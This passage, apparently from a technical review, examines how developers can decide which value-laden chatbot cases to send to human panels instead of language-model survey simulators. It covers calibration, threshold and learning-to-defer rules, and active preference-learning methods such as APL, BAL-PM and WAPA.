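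Stated percentages can still be right by accident. Without being asked to represent any country, one of the models matched opinion in Mongolia second best of the 66 places, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers were spread nearly evenly over the options, so a model that spreads its percentages evenly will score well there even without evidence. Similarly, a developer who sees 50% for the assisted-dying case (A) can't tell whether the model has evidence that people are evenly split or has no evidence at all.

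### Testing confidence against real answers

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested how well probabilities predict individual people's answers. They used fourteen *decision models*, which return a probability for every point on a rating scale instead of writing text. Each model received the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees, including age, education and job, and forecast their answers to 68 questions about work. Forecasts scored worse the further their probability lay from the person's actual answer. As a baseline, the researchers gave everyone the same forecast, based on how 163 other employees had answered.

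All fourteen models did worse than the baseline, mainly because their average forecasts were too high or too low. A statistical model trained on the 163 employees' profiles and answers improved on the baseline by only 1.0%, so the profiles held little information about individuals. The decision models ranked people about as well as this statistical model did. That makes the result more encouraging for a developer with some human answers, because correcting a wrong average is easier than supplying missing information about each person. Averaged over all 100 people, the probabilities were also much closer to the real distribution of answers than the rounded answers were.

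A more accurate model isn't always better calibrated. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) used models to predict which Luxembourgish comments a person would like or dislike. A model with 8 billion parameters was more accurate than one with 3 billion but worse calibrated. A longer history of the person's behaviour made the model more accurate but less confident. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the calibration error and widened the gap between the model's confidence when it was right and when it was wrong, which routing depends on. A developer should therefore recheck calibration whenever she changes the model or the prompt.

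Confidence also misleads when people have no opinion. Bafna and colleagues' model predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about Homeland, a Baltimore neighbourhood, but 56% said they knew nothing about it. In an early experiment by Verasight, the survey company behind Morris, Leff and Enns's study, simulated respondents almost never answered "don't know" to a question about housing rules. For a new case such as B, many panelists may not have formed a view, and a simulator that rarely predicts "don't know" would hide that.

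### Novelty

The simplest measure of novelty is whether past surveys have asked the question. A finer one uses *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists. If vⱼ is the embedding of case *j*, its novelty is

1 − the highest similarity between vⱼ and the embedding of any case that people have already judged.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* used the same kind of comparison to find the past answers most relevant to a new question. Routing cases by this comparison relies on the assumption that the simulator is accurate near familiar cases and less accurate farther from them.

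Verasight's results seem to support this. Morris and colleagues created 1,000 simulated adults from census records, gave them political attitudes modelled on about 15,000 real interviews, and had GPT-5.4 estimate how each would answer 16 questions. The average error was 6.6 points. It was 2.1 points for approval of President Trump and 1.8 for the party people planned to support in congressional elections, about as close as a second real poll of the same size would come. It was 12.8 for awareness of recent US action in Venezuela, which happened after the model's training data ended. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in finding that simulated ones fail. But it published its methods, and the errors on new questions are similar to those in other studies of this kind.

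The often-polled questions were also the ones that party loyalty predicts most easily, so novelty is not the only explanation for the simulation's errors. Morris and colleagues point out that party, ideology and past vote explain over 95% of the variation in the two questions the simulation predicted best. The simulation also missed by 11.0 points on the federal budget and 8.8 on statehood for Washington, DC, and neither is a new topic.

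An earlier Verasight report, *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026), helps to separate the two explanations. It compared GPT-5.2's predictions with 2,000 real people's answers to 52 questions submitted by researchers and pollsters. The average error was 14.5 points, ranging by topic from 12.1 for politics to 23.4 for health care. One question, which few pollsters can have asked before, was about interest in visiting a hypothetical "Trump Land" theme park. The error was only 3.8 points, presumably because the answer follows from views of Trump. The error was 30 points for whether people had received inadequate medical care and 33 for whether employers respect online degrees. Both subjects are familiar, but the answers depend on experiences that a demographic profile does not reveal.

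Bafna and colleagues' study is the cleanest test of novelty, because they fixed the predictions in advance. Their predicted ranking of the 22 questions by average answer correlated with the real ranking at 0.71. For the 12 questions that were new or had new answer scales, the correlation was 0.80. With so few questions, the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that novelty made the predictions worse. The three largest errors were all on questions the survey had asked in 2024, about how often people walk, where they want to live in three years and whether they had opened their windows.

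This is limited evidence about AI cases. Each simulated resident came with 258 answers from the real resident, so a question new to the survey was rarely far from something that person had already answered, but the fraud-reporting case is far from anything in a political panel's records.

### Predicting answers across topics

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested how well models predict a person's answers to some survey questions from their answers to others. They used a 2024 survey of 1,206 voters in Taiwan. They gave three open models each person's demographics and answers to 28 questions, and had the models predict the person's answers to 14 others. The prompt also showed how the population as a whole had answered.

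The best language model was right 52% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer gave 47%, and a *random forest* (a standard statistical model that combines many decision trees) trained on other respondents' answers to the same questions reached 58%. The language model's gain over the 47% baseline was about half the random forest's.

The models' average accuracy was 67% on which party people think best improves welfare, but 23% on where they stand on independence from China or unification with it. Part of this gap is due to the answer format, since the second question had eleven options. But the random forest reached 56% on that question, so the answers were predictable from the rest of the survey. Ku and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the models hedge on such a sensitive subject. The three models' accuracy on a topic usually differed by less than 8 points, so switching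 between them would not have fixed the weak topics.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* found a similar pattern in a Dutch panel. Simulated members came closest to the real distribution of answers on family, politics and religion, and did worse on social integration, leisure and personality. They were least accurate on questions where answers vary a lot and for people with unusual answers. For a developer, a record of past errors by topic is probably a better guide than novelty alone.

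### Learning to predict the simulator's error

The developer doesn't have to choose a signal by guesswork. She can train a model to predict the simulator's error from all the signals together:

1. Pick some cases at random and put them to people.
2. Measure how far the simulator's prediction was from the human answers in each case.
3. Record what was available before anyone answered, such as the spread between models, the stated percentages, the novelty, the topic and the answer format.
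4. Train a model to predict the error from these features, and apply it to the remaining cases.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* tested this idea on 132,887 predictions of individual answers. The simulated panel member gave exactly the same answer as the real one about 53% of the time. A model that predicted these matches from the topic, the form of the question and the person's characteristics had an AUC of 0.77, or 0.74 without information about which study a question came from. These scores are useful, given that none of the features requires a human answer to the new question.

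Adding a measure of how much people's real answers varied raised the AUC to 0.82, and this variation was the strongest predictor. However, a developer doesn't have that measure for a new case until she has asked people. Because the variation also reflects public division, a developer who wants the panel's share should train on the error in that share instead of the error for each person.

Measuring that error takes care, because a small group of panelists gives only a rough idea of the real share. Suppose the developer spends 1,000 of her 5,000 answers on 40 random cases, with 25 panelists each. For a case on which the panel is evenly split, the approval rate from 25 panelists has a standard error of about 9 points, so a perfect prediction would often look wrong. If the simulator predicts a share *f*, and a share *x* of *n* panelists out of *N* approve, an unbiased estimate of the squared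 error is

(f − x)² − x(1 − x)(1 − n/N) / (n − 1).

If 14 of 25 people approve in case A, the first term is 0.0036 and the correction is 0.0077. The result is slightly below zero, so there is no sign of an error. If 15 of 25 approve in case C, the result is 0.115, which corresponds to an error of about 34 points.

The main advantage of a learned predictor is that it can find cases like C. If the random sample contains several cases in which the models agreed and people didn't, the predictor can learn what those cases have in common. With only 40 cases, it can learn from only a few features. The developer should also test the predictor on questions it has not seen. If the same question appears in both training and testing with different people's answers, the test may only show that the predictor recognizes the question.

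A learned predictor doesn't always help. In the shopper simulations, *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* trained a selector to choose between predictions, using only information available in advance. The selector did about as well as weighting all the predictions equally. A developer should compare any learned predictor with a simple rule, such as sending the cases with the widest spread to human panels.

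| Signal | Cost | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers from one model | Perhaps 20 model calls per case | Unstable predictions | Errors the model makes every time; it also confuses public division with uncertainty |
| Several prompts or personas | One call per prompt | Predictions that depend on wording or on which facts the prompt includes | Errors that appear under every prompt |
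| Several models | One call per model | Cases where some model must be far off, such as B | Errors the models share, as in C |
| Token probabilities | One call, if the provider reveals them | Answers the model finds hard to choose between | Many errors and divided publics, because the probabilities are too concentrated |
| Stated percentages | One call | Cases where the model predicts a close split | Whether a 50% prediction reflects evidence or a safe guess |
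| Novelty | One embedding per case, plus an archive of judged cases | Events and issues that arose after the model's training | Errors on familiar questions that depend on personal experience |
| Learned error predictor | Human answers to a random sample, such as 1,000 of the 5,000 | Kinds of case where the simulator has failed before, even confidently | Kinds of case that the sample doesn't include |

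## When a case is worth a panel's time: costs, stakes and legitimacy

An uncertainty score ranks the cases, but the developer still has to decide how many to send to a human panel. That depends on what human answers cost, how much harm a wrong label would do, and whether an accurate prediction can replace people's judgment at all.

### The threshold rule

Suppose the developer needs a yes/no label for each case and calls a response *acceptable* if at least two-thirds of the panel would approve of it. Write *q* for the probability that the simulator's label is wrong, *L* for the cost of a wrong label and *k* for the cost of asking people. Keeping the simulated label costs *qL* on average. Asking costs *k* and nothing more, provided the panel's answer settles the matter. The developer should therefore ask whenever

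qL > k, which is the same as q > k / L.

Say ten panelists judge a case for $2 each, or $20 in all. In an ordinary case, where a wrong label might make a chatbot's tone irritating and cost $200, the threshold for sending it to a human panel is 20/200, or 10%. In a grave case, where a wrong label might lead the chatbot to report an innocent employee to the police and cost $10,000, the threshold is 0.2%.

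The rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, so that a machine could reject a doubtful character instead of guessing. Applying the rule takes only a rough estimate of *q*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 20%, the rule keeps the label whether the model's confidence is 88% or 96%.

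In the fraud-reporting case (B), only the model that predicts 80% approval puts the response over the two-thirds bar. If the developer trusts the three models equally, the label "not acceptable" has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. Even at the ordinary stake of $200, the expected loss is $67, so it is worth paying $20 to ask the panel. The assisted-dying case (A) stays with the simulator, because the real share would have to be about 17 points above the models' average to change the label. If a simple majority were enough, the same predictions would make A's label almost as likely to be wrong as right. The companionship case (C) also stays with the simulator, but its label is wrong because the panel's real approval falls short of the bar.

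Wrongly accepting a response and wrongly refusing one can also have different costs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the rule for any table of losses: pick the label with the lowest expected loss, unless that loss exceeds the cost of rejecting the case, which here means sending it to people. Suppose that a wrong acceptance costs $10,000, a wrong refusal costs $200, and asking people costs $20. The developer should then accept the response if the probability that it is acceptable exceeds 99.8%, refuse it if the probability is below 10%, and ask people otherwise.

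Many developers have a fixed number of panel answers instead of a price for each. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow with solving this version in 1957 too. The developer ranks cases by expected loss, *qL*, and sends them to the panel in that order until the answers run out. A grave case with a 1% chance of error and an expected loss of $100 therefore goes ahead of an ordinary case with a 30% chance of error and an expected loss of $60.

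Sending the first cases on the list to people prevents the most errors. In 1970 Chow found that extra rejections remove errors at a rate equal to the threshold, and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) notes that rejecting more cases therefore becomes less rewarding as the error rate falls. At a threshold of 10%, sending ten more cases to people prevents about one error, but at 0.2% it takes 500 cases. With ten answers per case, that would use all 5,000 of the developer's answers.

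### When ten answers don't settle the matter

Ten answers from a panel of 100 leave a lot of room for chance. In case C, ten panelists drawn at random would include seven or more who approve, enough to pass the two-thirds bar, 37% of the time. If *e* is the probability that the human answers lead to the wrong label, asking costs *k* + *eL*, and the rule becomes

q > k / L + e.

*Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of consulting an expert as a weighted penalty for the expert's mistakes plus a fee. Asking all 100 panelists removes sampling error but costs $200.

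| Who judges the case | Cost | Chance of a wrong human label | Threshold, ordinary case | Threshold, grave case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten panelists, if their answer settled the matter | $20 | 0% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Ten panelists, in a case like C | $20 | 37% | 47% | 37% |
| The full panel of 100 | $200 | 0% | 100% | 2% |

A full panel is never worth its price in an ordinary case, but it can easily be worth it in a grave one. Ten answers are least reliable when the real share is close to the bar. The developer can't know in advance which cases those are, though the predicted shares give her a rough idea. She can also lower the error by combining the ten answers with the simulator's prediction, if that prediction is good.

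### Can anyone trust a simulator at 0.2%?

The threshold rule also assumes that confidence is calibrated. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had language models judge pairs of responses and tried to keep only a set of judgments that would match the human majority at least 90% of the time. On a dataset of text summaries, they took GPT-4's confidence at face value and kept every judgment with at least 90% confidence. This kept 89.6% of the cases, but the kept judgments reached the target in only 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

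Their own method sets the confidence threshold using 500 cases that people have already labelled. It starts at a very high confidence level and works down, calculating at each level an upper limit on how often the model disagrees with people, allowing for chance. It stops before that limit passes 10%. Combined with a cascade of three models, the method reached the target in 90.8% of the splits and kept 55.7% of the cases.

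The same statistics show why the developer can't establish that she meets a threshold of 0.2%. To establish an error rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence, she needs people to check 22 simulated labels and find no mistakes. For 0.2%, she needs 1,151, which is more cases than she has. Even at ten answers each, checking them would take more than twice her budget. If people checked 500 cases and found no mistakes, the lowest error rate she could establish would be about 0.5%. A newer model wouldn't reduce these numbers, because they don't depend on how good the simulator is.

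A guarantee across all cases also does not ensure accuracy on rare ones. If 20 of the 1,000 cases are grave, a simulator could be wrong on all 20 and still be 98% accurate overall.

For grave cases, the developer should therefore ignore the confidence score and always ask people. Putting 20 grave cases to the full panel takes 2,000 answers, or 40% of the budget, and leaves 3,000 for the other 980 cases. If 100 cases were grave, full panels would take twice the budget. She would then have to accept smaller panels or have the chatbot take the more cautious option until people have judged the case.

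### Learning to defer

So far the developer has built the simulator first and then decided which predictions to keep. *Learning to defer* trains the predictor and the decision to hand over a case together. In the setup of Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, a model either makes a prediction or outputs PASS, and a human decides the passed cases. Training minimizes the loss of the whole system,

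sum over all cases of (1 − s) × the model's loss + s × the human's loss,

where *s* is 1 for a case that goes to the human and 0 otherwise. Madras and colleagues prove that if the human's loss is the same in every case, this is equivalent to charging a fixed price for each PASS, as in Chow's rule.

A fixed penalty for passing cases to a human can lead a model to pass on the wrong ones when human accuracy varies. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. With a fixed penalty, it would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

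The researchers tested the idea with simulated decision-makers. In one test, a second model with extra information about criminal defendants stood in for the human, and the researchers flipped 30% of its decisions about younger defendants. This made it less accurate overall than the first model. The best deferring systems still outperformed both, because they deferred more of the cases in which the simulated human was reliable.

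*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) adds "defer" as an extra output next to the possible labels and trains them all together. The best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. Joint training lets a small model focus on the cases the expert handles badly. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for a method that estimated the model's and the expert's reliability separately. On a hate-speech dataset, the two methods were almost equal, at 92.9% and 92.4%.

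Routing by confidence also widened a gap in false positives in that experiment. The classifier alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, with a gap of 0.226 in the false positive rate. The simulated expert's gap was only 0.03, but when a confidence rule divided the tweets between them, the gap was 0.449, about twice the classifier's. A developer therefore has to check the final labels for each group, because the combined system's gap can be larger than the classifier's or the expert's.

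Joint training probably adds less for a public panel than for a doctor. A doctor can be wrong about a tumour, but the full panel's verdict is the right answer by definition, so the only human error is the sampling error from asking a few members, which the developer can calculate without training anything. Joint training could still help if she fine-tunes the simulator, since the simulator would not need to learn about the kinds of cases that always go to people. Panels also change over time and leave many cases unanswered. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who vary, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method for missing expert answers.

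### Trying a stronger model first

Before paying for human answers, the developer can put an uncertain case to a stronger model. If that costs 10 cents a case, trying it on 100 cases costs $10, and settling just one of them saves her $20. In Jung and colleagues' cascade, a small model judges first, and the case moves to a larger one only if the small model's confidence is too low. In the test on summaries, the two cheaper models supplied 56.5% of the judgments that the cascade kept.

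Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used a small model trained on human preferences to predict which of two responses is better, and sent the pairs it was unsure about to DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Sending 42.5% of the pairs raised accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs, from 87.3% to 91.6%. Sending the same number at random gave 89.1%, and sending every pair gave 92.3%.

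However, most of this gain came from questions with a right answer. Accuracy rose from 90.0% to 97.0% on reasoning pairs, but only from 89.4% to 90.0% on safety pairs, which are closest to value-laden cases. Random selection did better on safety pairs, at 91.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.1% on them, so consulting it could add little. Xu and colleagues expect a stronger judge to help little where human preferences are inherently divided. They suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators in future work.

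A stronger model can also be worse at predicting people. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Effective and Efficient LLM Social Survey Simulation* that it may rely on its general knowledge and depart from what a respondent's past answers suggest. They trained a small model to choose, for each question and respondent, which language model to use and how many past answers to show it. On a US election survey, this predicted 68.8% of answers correctly, against 65.5% for the best single setup, and cut computing costs by 37%.

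In a value-laden case, the right answer is whatever the panel would say, so a stronger model's answer is still a forecast of the panel's verdict. It should replace a weaker model's forecast only if the stronger model has matched people's answers more often on similar cases. Better reasoning brings a model closer to the right answer in mathematics, where anyone can check the proof, but in a value-laden case a model can argue well for a view that most panelists reject.

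### Does a matching label have the panel's authority?

Everything so far treats the panel as an expensive way to get the right label. The case for letting a simulated label stand can be put as a short argument:

1. A label has authority because it matches what the panel would say.
2. When a calibrated simulator is confident enough, its label matches what the panel would say.
3. Therefore, a confident simulated label may stand without anyone asking the panel.

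The second premise depends on evidence. It is plausible for ordinary cases when people have checked the simulator on similar ones, but nobody can establish it to the standard that grave cases require. It can also hold on average but fail for one group. Courtney Kennedy, Pew's vice president of methods and innovation, told Gramlich that AI estimates tend to represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones.

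Kennedy mainly objects to the first premise. She accepts that AI may become better at imitating people's answers, but says a core point of polling is that "we ask real people about their views." She argues that polls give the public a voice and let leaders know what hardships people face. On this view, even a perfect simulator would not give people that voice. Similarly, an election forecast that was always right would not be a reason to cancel the election, because a government's authority comes partly from people having voted.

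The weight of this objection depends on how the developer uses the label. If she announces that the public finds a response acceptable, readers will assume that someone asked the public. A good forecast is enough if she only uses the label to decide which of two draft responses to develop further. Training data falls in between, because the labels shape how a chatbot treats millions of users who never see them. At a minimum, she should record how many people judged the case behind each label, including when none did. Li and colleagues similarly say that their own simulated answers should not substitute for informed responses from real people.

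One reply to Kennedy is that surveys already contain answers nobody gave. When a respondent skips a question, statisticians often fill the gap with an estimate based on similar respondents (*imputation*). Weighting also counts some respondents more heavily to represent people who did not answer. Few people would say these adjustments deprive a survey of its authority.

But imputation normally supplies a small share of the answers to a question that many people did answer. In the running example, the simulator would supply 95% of the answers, and for a case that no panelist has seen, it would supply all of them. The comparison with imputation therefore supports filling in the remaining answers when a good number of panelists have judged a case, but gives little support to labels that rest on no human answers.

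A more persuasive reply is that asking the panel about every case also weakens people's voice. If the developer spread her budget evenly, only 5 of the 100 panelists would judge each case. If the simulator handles the easy cases, more panelists can take part in each case where their judgment could change the result.

This works only if the right cases reach the panel. Cases are classed as hard based on the simulator's own scores, so case C never reaches the panel. Panelists who would object to the response can't raise the issue, because they don't know the case exists. Letting panelists see a sample of the simulated labels and call for a vote would partly address this. It would also give the labels they didn't challenge somewhat more authority than a forecast alone would have.

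### Who sets the threshold?

The threshold depends on the cost of a wrong label, and setting that cost is also a value judgment. Suppose the simulator has a 4% chance of mislabeling a response in which a chatbot reports a colleague's behaviour to a manager. If the developer counts only her own costs, perhaps $200 for handling a complaint, the expected loss is $8, and she keeps the label. If she also counts the harm to a colleague who loses a job over a false report, she might put the cost at $10,000. The expected loss is then $400, and she sends the case to a human panel.

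The developer also has a reason to set the cost of a wrong label low, because she pays for the human answers while users and third parties bear much of the harm from errors. The technical literature generally leaves this choice to whoever runs the system. Whoever applies Jung and colleagues' method specifies the acceptable rate of disagreement with people, and Li and colleagues themselves chose how heavily to weigh computing costs against accuracy.

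One remedy is to have the panel judge the stakes. If the developer sorts her cases into 20 kinds and 25 panelists rate how serious a mistake would be in each, the ratings take 500 answers, or 10% of the budget, and she can reuse them for new cases of the same kinds. The panel would not have full control, because she would still choose the kinds and decide how to turn the ratings into thresholds, but outsiders could challenge both choices if she published them.

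At a 4% chance of error and $20 for ten answers, the break-even cost of a mistake is $500. The panel has to decide only whether a wrong label in such a case would do more than $500 worth of harm, which is much easier than agreeing on an exact amount.

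## Choosing which judgments to ask for, and from whom

The threshold rule considers each case separately and treats panelists as interchangeable. That works if each answer only settles its own case. But the developer may also feed the answers back into the simulator or train a chatbot on them, so that an answer to one case changes the predictions for others. And if she wants each panelist's own verdicts, it matters whom she asks. In these situations, she needs an *acquisition rule*, a formula that ranks the questions she could ask panelists by how much she expects an answer to help.

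### Active preference learning

The first such rules for language models chose comparisons regardless of who would judge them. In *active preference learning*, a developer starts with a large pool of prompts, each with two responses that nobody has compared. She has people judge a small batch, trains a model on their choices, and uses it to pick the next batch.

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, built a rule for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model to make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. DPO has no separate model of people's preferences, but it implies one. If the model gave response *y* the probability p₀(y) before training and gives it p(y) now, the implied score of the response is

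r(y) = β log(p(y) / p₀(y)),

where β is a constant. The wider the gap between two responses' scores, the more confident the model is about which one people prefer.

The rule, Active Preference Learning (APL), first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, which here means those where the model is least sure what to write. From these it picks the pairs with the widest gap between the two scores, where the model's implied preference is most certain. Muldrew and colleagues wanted to find cases where the model is confidently wrong, because DPO weights each training example by the probability the model had given that the response people rejected was the better one. If the model is 95% sure of its preference, the example gets a weight of 0.95 when people disagree and 0.05 when they agree.

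Comparisons the model is 95% confident about get a higher average weight than those at 50% only if the model is wrong about more than half of them. When 95% confidence is well calibrated, the average weight is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, while a comparison at 50% always gets 0.5. Muldrew and colleagues expected frequent errors early in training, and their rule raised the win rate (how often a judge preferred the trained model's response) by 1 to 6% on average. The models had only about a billion parameters. GPT-4 was the judge and also supplied the training labels, so the experiment didn't test the rule on human answers.

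Later tests have been less favorable. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared a two-step rule modelled on APL with random selection, using newer models and equal budgets, and found random selection hard to beat. One likely reason is that a strong model already generates varied and relevant candidates, which leaves less for a selection rule to improve.

### Why good questions can make a bad batch

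BALD is an alternative rule that favours cases on which confident models contradict each other. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier attempt by Gleave and Irving to use BALD for preferences did no better than random selection. Melo and colleagues blame poor uncertainty estimates and BALD's assumption that the model updates after every answer. Many people label at the same time, and retraining a large model after each answer is impractical, so developers choose questions in batches.

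A batch of individually good questions can be repetitive. Suppose ten of the 1,000 cases are near copies of the fraud-reporting case (B), with the chatbot working for a hospital in one and a school in another. Each has a mutual information of 0.185 bits, so BALD ranks all ten near the top. If one panelist answers each, the scores add up to 1.85 bits. That is more than the log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits there are to learn about which of three equally trusted models is right. If the same model is right about all ten cases, the ten answers together yield about 0.92 bits, half the sum of the scores.

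Melo and colleagues' rule, called BAL-PM, adds a reward for variety:

score = mutual information + β × entropy of the chosen prompts.

The second term measures how spread out the chosen prompts are, using their embeddings. In practice, a prompt's score falls for every prompt already chosen near it. Once the developer has picked the hospital version of case B, the school version drops down the list, even before anyone has answered. For the first term, the researchers trained several small networks on top of one frozen language model, which takes much less computation than training several full models.

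Melo and colleagues tested the rule, BAL-PM, on two sets of human preferences between summaries. It needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to learn the preferences equally well on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles. The labels came from real people, but the researchers took them from existing datasets instead of collecting new ones. They note that labellers in such datasets typically agree with each other only 60 to 75% of the time. This disagreement matters for value-laden cases, but the rule treats it as noise around one shared preference.

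### Scoring a question by the error it would remove

In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding and colleagues propose Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), which does not assume that people share the same preferences. Each possible question pairs one person with one comparison of two responses. The simulator gives a probability *p* that this person prefers the first response. If the developer asks the question, the person's real answer replaces the prediction. Otherwise, the prediction stays in the training data.

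An answer is therefore worth the error it removes. WAPA estimates that error with the formula given earlier, the expected squared error (or *Brier loss*) when the reference models' predictions average μ:

μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p² = (μ − p)² + μ(1 − μ).

| Simulator's prediction *p* | References' average μ | Gap (μ − p)² | Uncertainty μ(1 − μ) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
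| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

A confident prediction that the other models contradict scores higher than a prediction of 50%. If the simulator puts a panelist at 90% and the references average 50%, the score is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41, while a prediction of 50% scores 0.25 whatever the references predict. An entropy rule would reverse this ranking because it uses only *p*. It also couldn't distinguish the first row from the last two.

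The references need to differ from the simulator, but they can agree with each other because the score uses only their average. If the developer uses the average of her three models as the simulator and the same three as references, *p* always equals μ and the score becomes p(1 − p), which ranks questions in the same order as entropy. She would have to keep at least one good model out of the simulator to get any benefit. The score stays low when every model shares the error, as in the companionship case (C).

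### Weighing one panelist's gain against another's

Suppose ten of the 100 panelists have just joined, and the simulator knows so little about them that it predicts 50% for every case. All their questions score 0.25. For each of the other 90, the simulator does well on 940 cases, which score 0.09, and has a contradicted prediction on 60, which score 0.41. A developer who always asks the highest-scoring question will use all 5,000 answers on these 5,400 contradicted predictions and never ask the newcomers anything, although the simulator predicts their answers worst.

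This allocation is right if her only goal is to cut the total error. WAPA lets her choose another goal. It gives each person *i* a *utility* Uᵢ, which is 1 minus the average expected loss over all that person's comparisons, with a loss of zero for any the person has answered. The newcomers start at 0.75 and the others at about 0.89. WAPA then maximizes a measure of social welfare,

J = w₁h(U₁ + ε) + w₂h(U₂ + ε) + …, where h(u) = u^ρ / ρ.

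(For ρ = 0, h is the logarithm.) The weight wᵢ is larger for people whom the application has to serve well. The parameter ρ can't exceed 1. At ρ = 1, a gain counts the same whoever receives it. The lower ρ is, the more a gain counts when it goes to someone with low utility, meaning someone the simulator predicts badly. The constant ε is a small positive shift, 0.5 in the main experiments.

For a question with score *s*, the gain in welfare is roughly proportional to

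s × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^(ρ − 1).

With equal weights, ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, the last factor is about 1.9 times as large for a newcomer as for anyone else, so a newcomer's question counts as if it scored 0.47, which is higher than 0.41. WAPA would put about 120 questions to each newcomer before asking anybody else. By then the newcomers' utility has risen to about 0.78, and the two groups' questions count equally.

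The algorithm is simple:

1. Compute every score from the models' predictions.
2. Find the question with the largest welfare gain and put it on the list.
3. Raise that person's estimated utility, which lowers the priority of his or her other questions.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then send the whole list to people.

Ding and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the best overall plan, although algorithms that take the best next step without looking ahead often miss it. The algorithm considers each person's questions in order of score, and a gain counts for less as that person's utility rises, so no later question to the same person can be worth more than an earlier one. Asking one person also leaves everybody else's utility unchanged. The largest remaining gain is therefore always available, and picking the largest gains one by one produces the highest possible total.

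The theorem covers the *estimated* welfare, with the models' predictions held fixed. It holds even if the reference models are badly wrong, in which case the algorithm optimizes an inaccurate estimate. It also assumes that an answer improves only its own comparison. Ten near copies of case B each count in full, so the objective, unlike BAL-PM's, doesn't penalize redundancy. Extending the guarantee to rounds of questions, where earlier answers change later predictions, is an open problem. A second theorem bounds the error of a model trained on the resulting data, under assumptions such as independent answers, but it doesn't show that the allocation with the highest welfare produces the best trained model.

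### What a fifth of the answers achieved

Ding and colleagues tested WAPA by replaying data in which they already had every answer. Their main test used *Roleplay*, a set of written profiles of invented people (personas) whose preferences a language model had generated. In the African collection, for example, 77 personas each had 612 comparisons, and a 20% budget allowed 9,424 answers. The simulator was a small model, Qwen3-4B, and the references were three larger ones (Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash). The table gives the average utility over the four main collections, with equal weights and ρ = 1.

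| Rule | What it asks about first | Utility, average persona | Utility, worst-predicted tenth | Share of the initial error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | – | 81.6% | 77.5% | 0% |
| APL | Pairs with the most confident implied preference | 82.6% | 78.9% | 5% |
| Random | Any question | 85.3% | 82.0% | 20% |
| Entropy | Predictions nearest 50% | 86.5% | 82.2% | 27% |
| BAL-PM | Disagreement between references, plus variety | 86.7% | 83.2% | 28% |
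| Reference disagreement | The widest spread between references | 87.1% | 83.6% | 30% |
| WAPA | The largest expected error | 90.1% | 87.4% | 46% |
| Oracle | The largest real error, using the hidden answers | 96.6% | 94.3% | 82% |

Revealing a random fifth of the answers removes about a fifth of the error, so random selection is a fair baseline. WAPA removed more than twice as much with the same number of answers. The *oracle* chose its questions by looking at all the answers, which no developer can do, but it shows how much more improvement is possible. APL did far worse than random selection, as one would expect of a rule that selects predictions that are mostly right. The comparison isn't entirely fair to APL, which was designed for repeated rounds of training but chose only a single batch here.

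For the worst-predicted tenth of people, selecting by entropy was barely better than selecting at random. The gain ranged from 0.6 points in the Asian collection to slightly below zero in the European one. Entropy identifies people the simulator is unsure about, but the worst-predicted people are probably those it is confidently wrong about. A developer who routes cases by the simulator's uncertainty could therefore report a better average while doing almost nothing for the people the simulator misrepresents most.

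Nearly all of WAPA's advantage came from one part of its score, the gap between the simulator and the references. Using the gap alone gave an average utility within 0.07 points of the full score's, while using the uncertainty part alone was 2.3 to 2.7 points worse. A related weakness in the evidence is that the references were much better predictors than the simulator. With no human answers, replacing Qwen3-4B's predictions with the references' average gave a utility of 85.1%, against 85.3% for asking a fifth of the questions at random. For the worst-predicted tenth, the replacement reached 83.2%, which was better than random asking.

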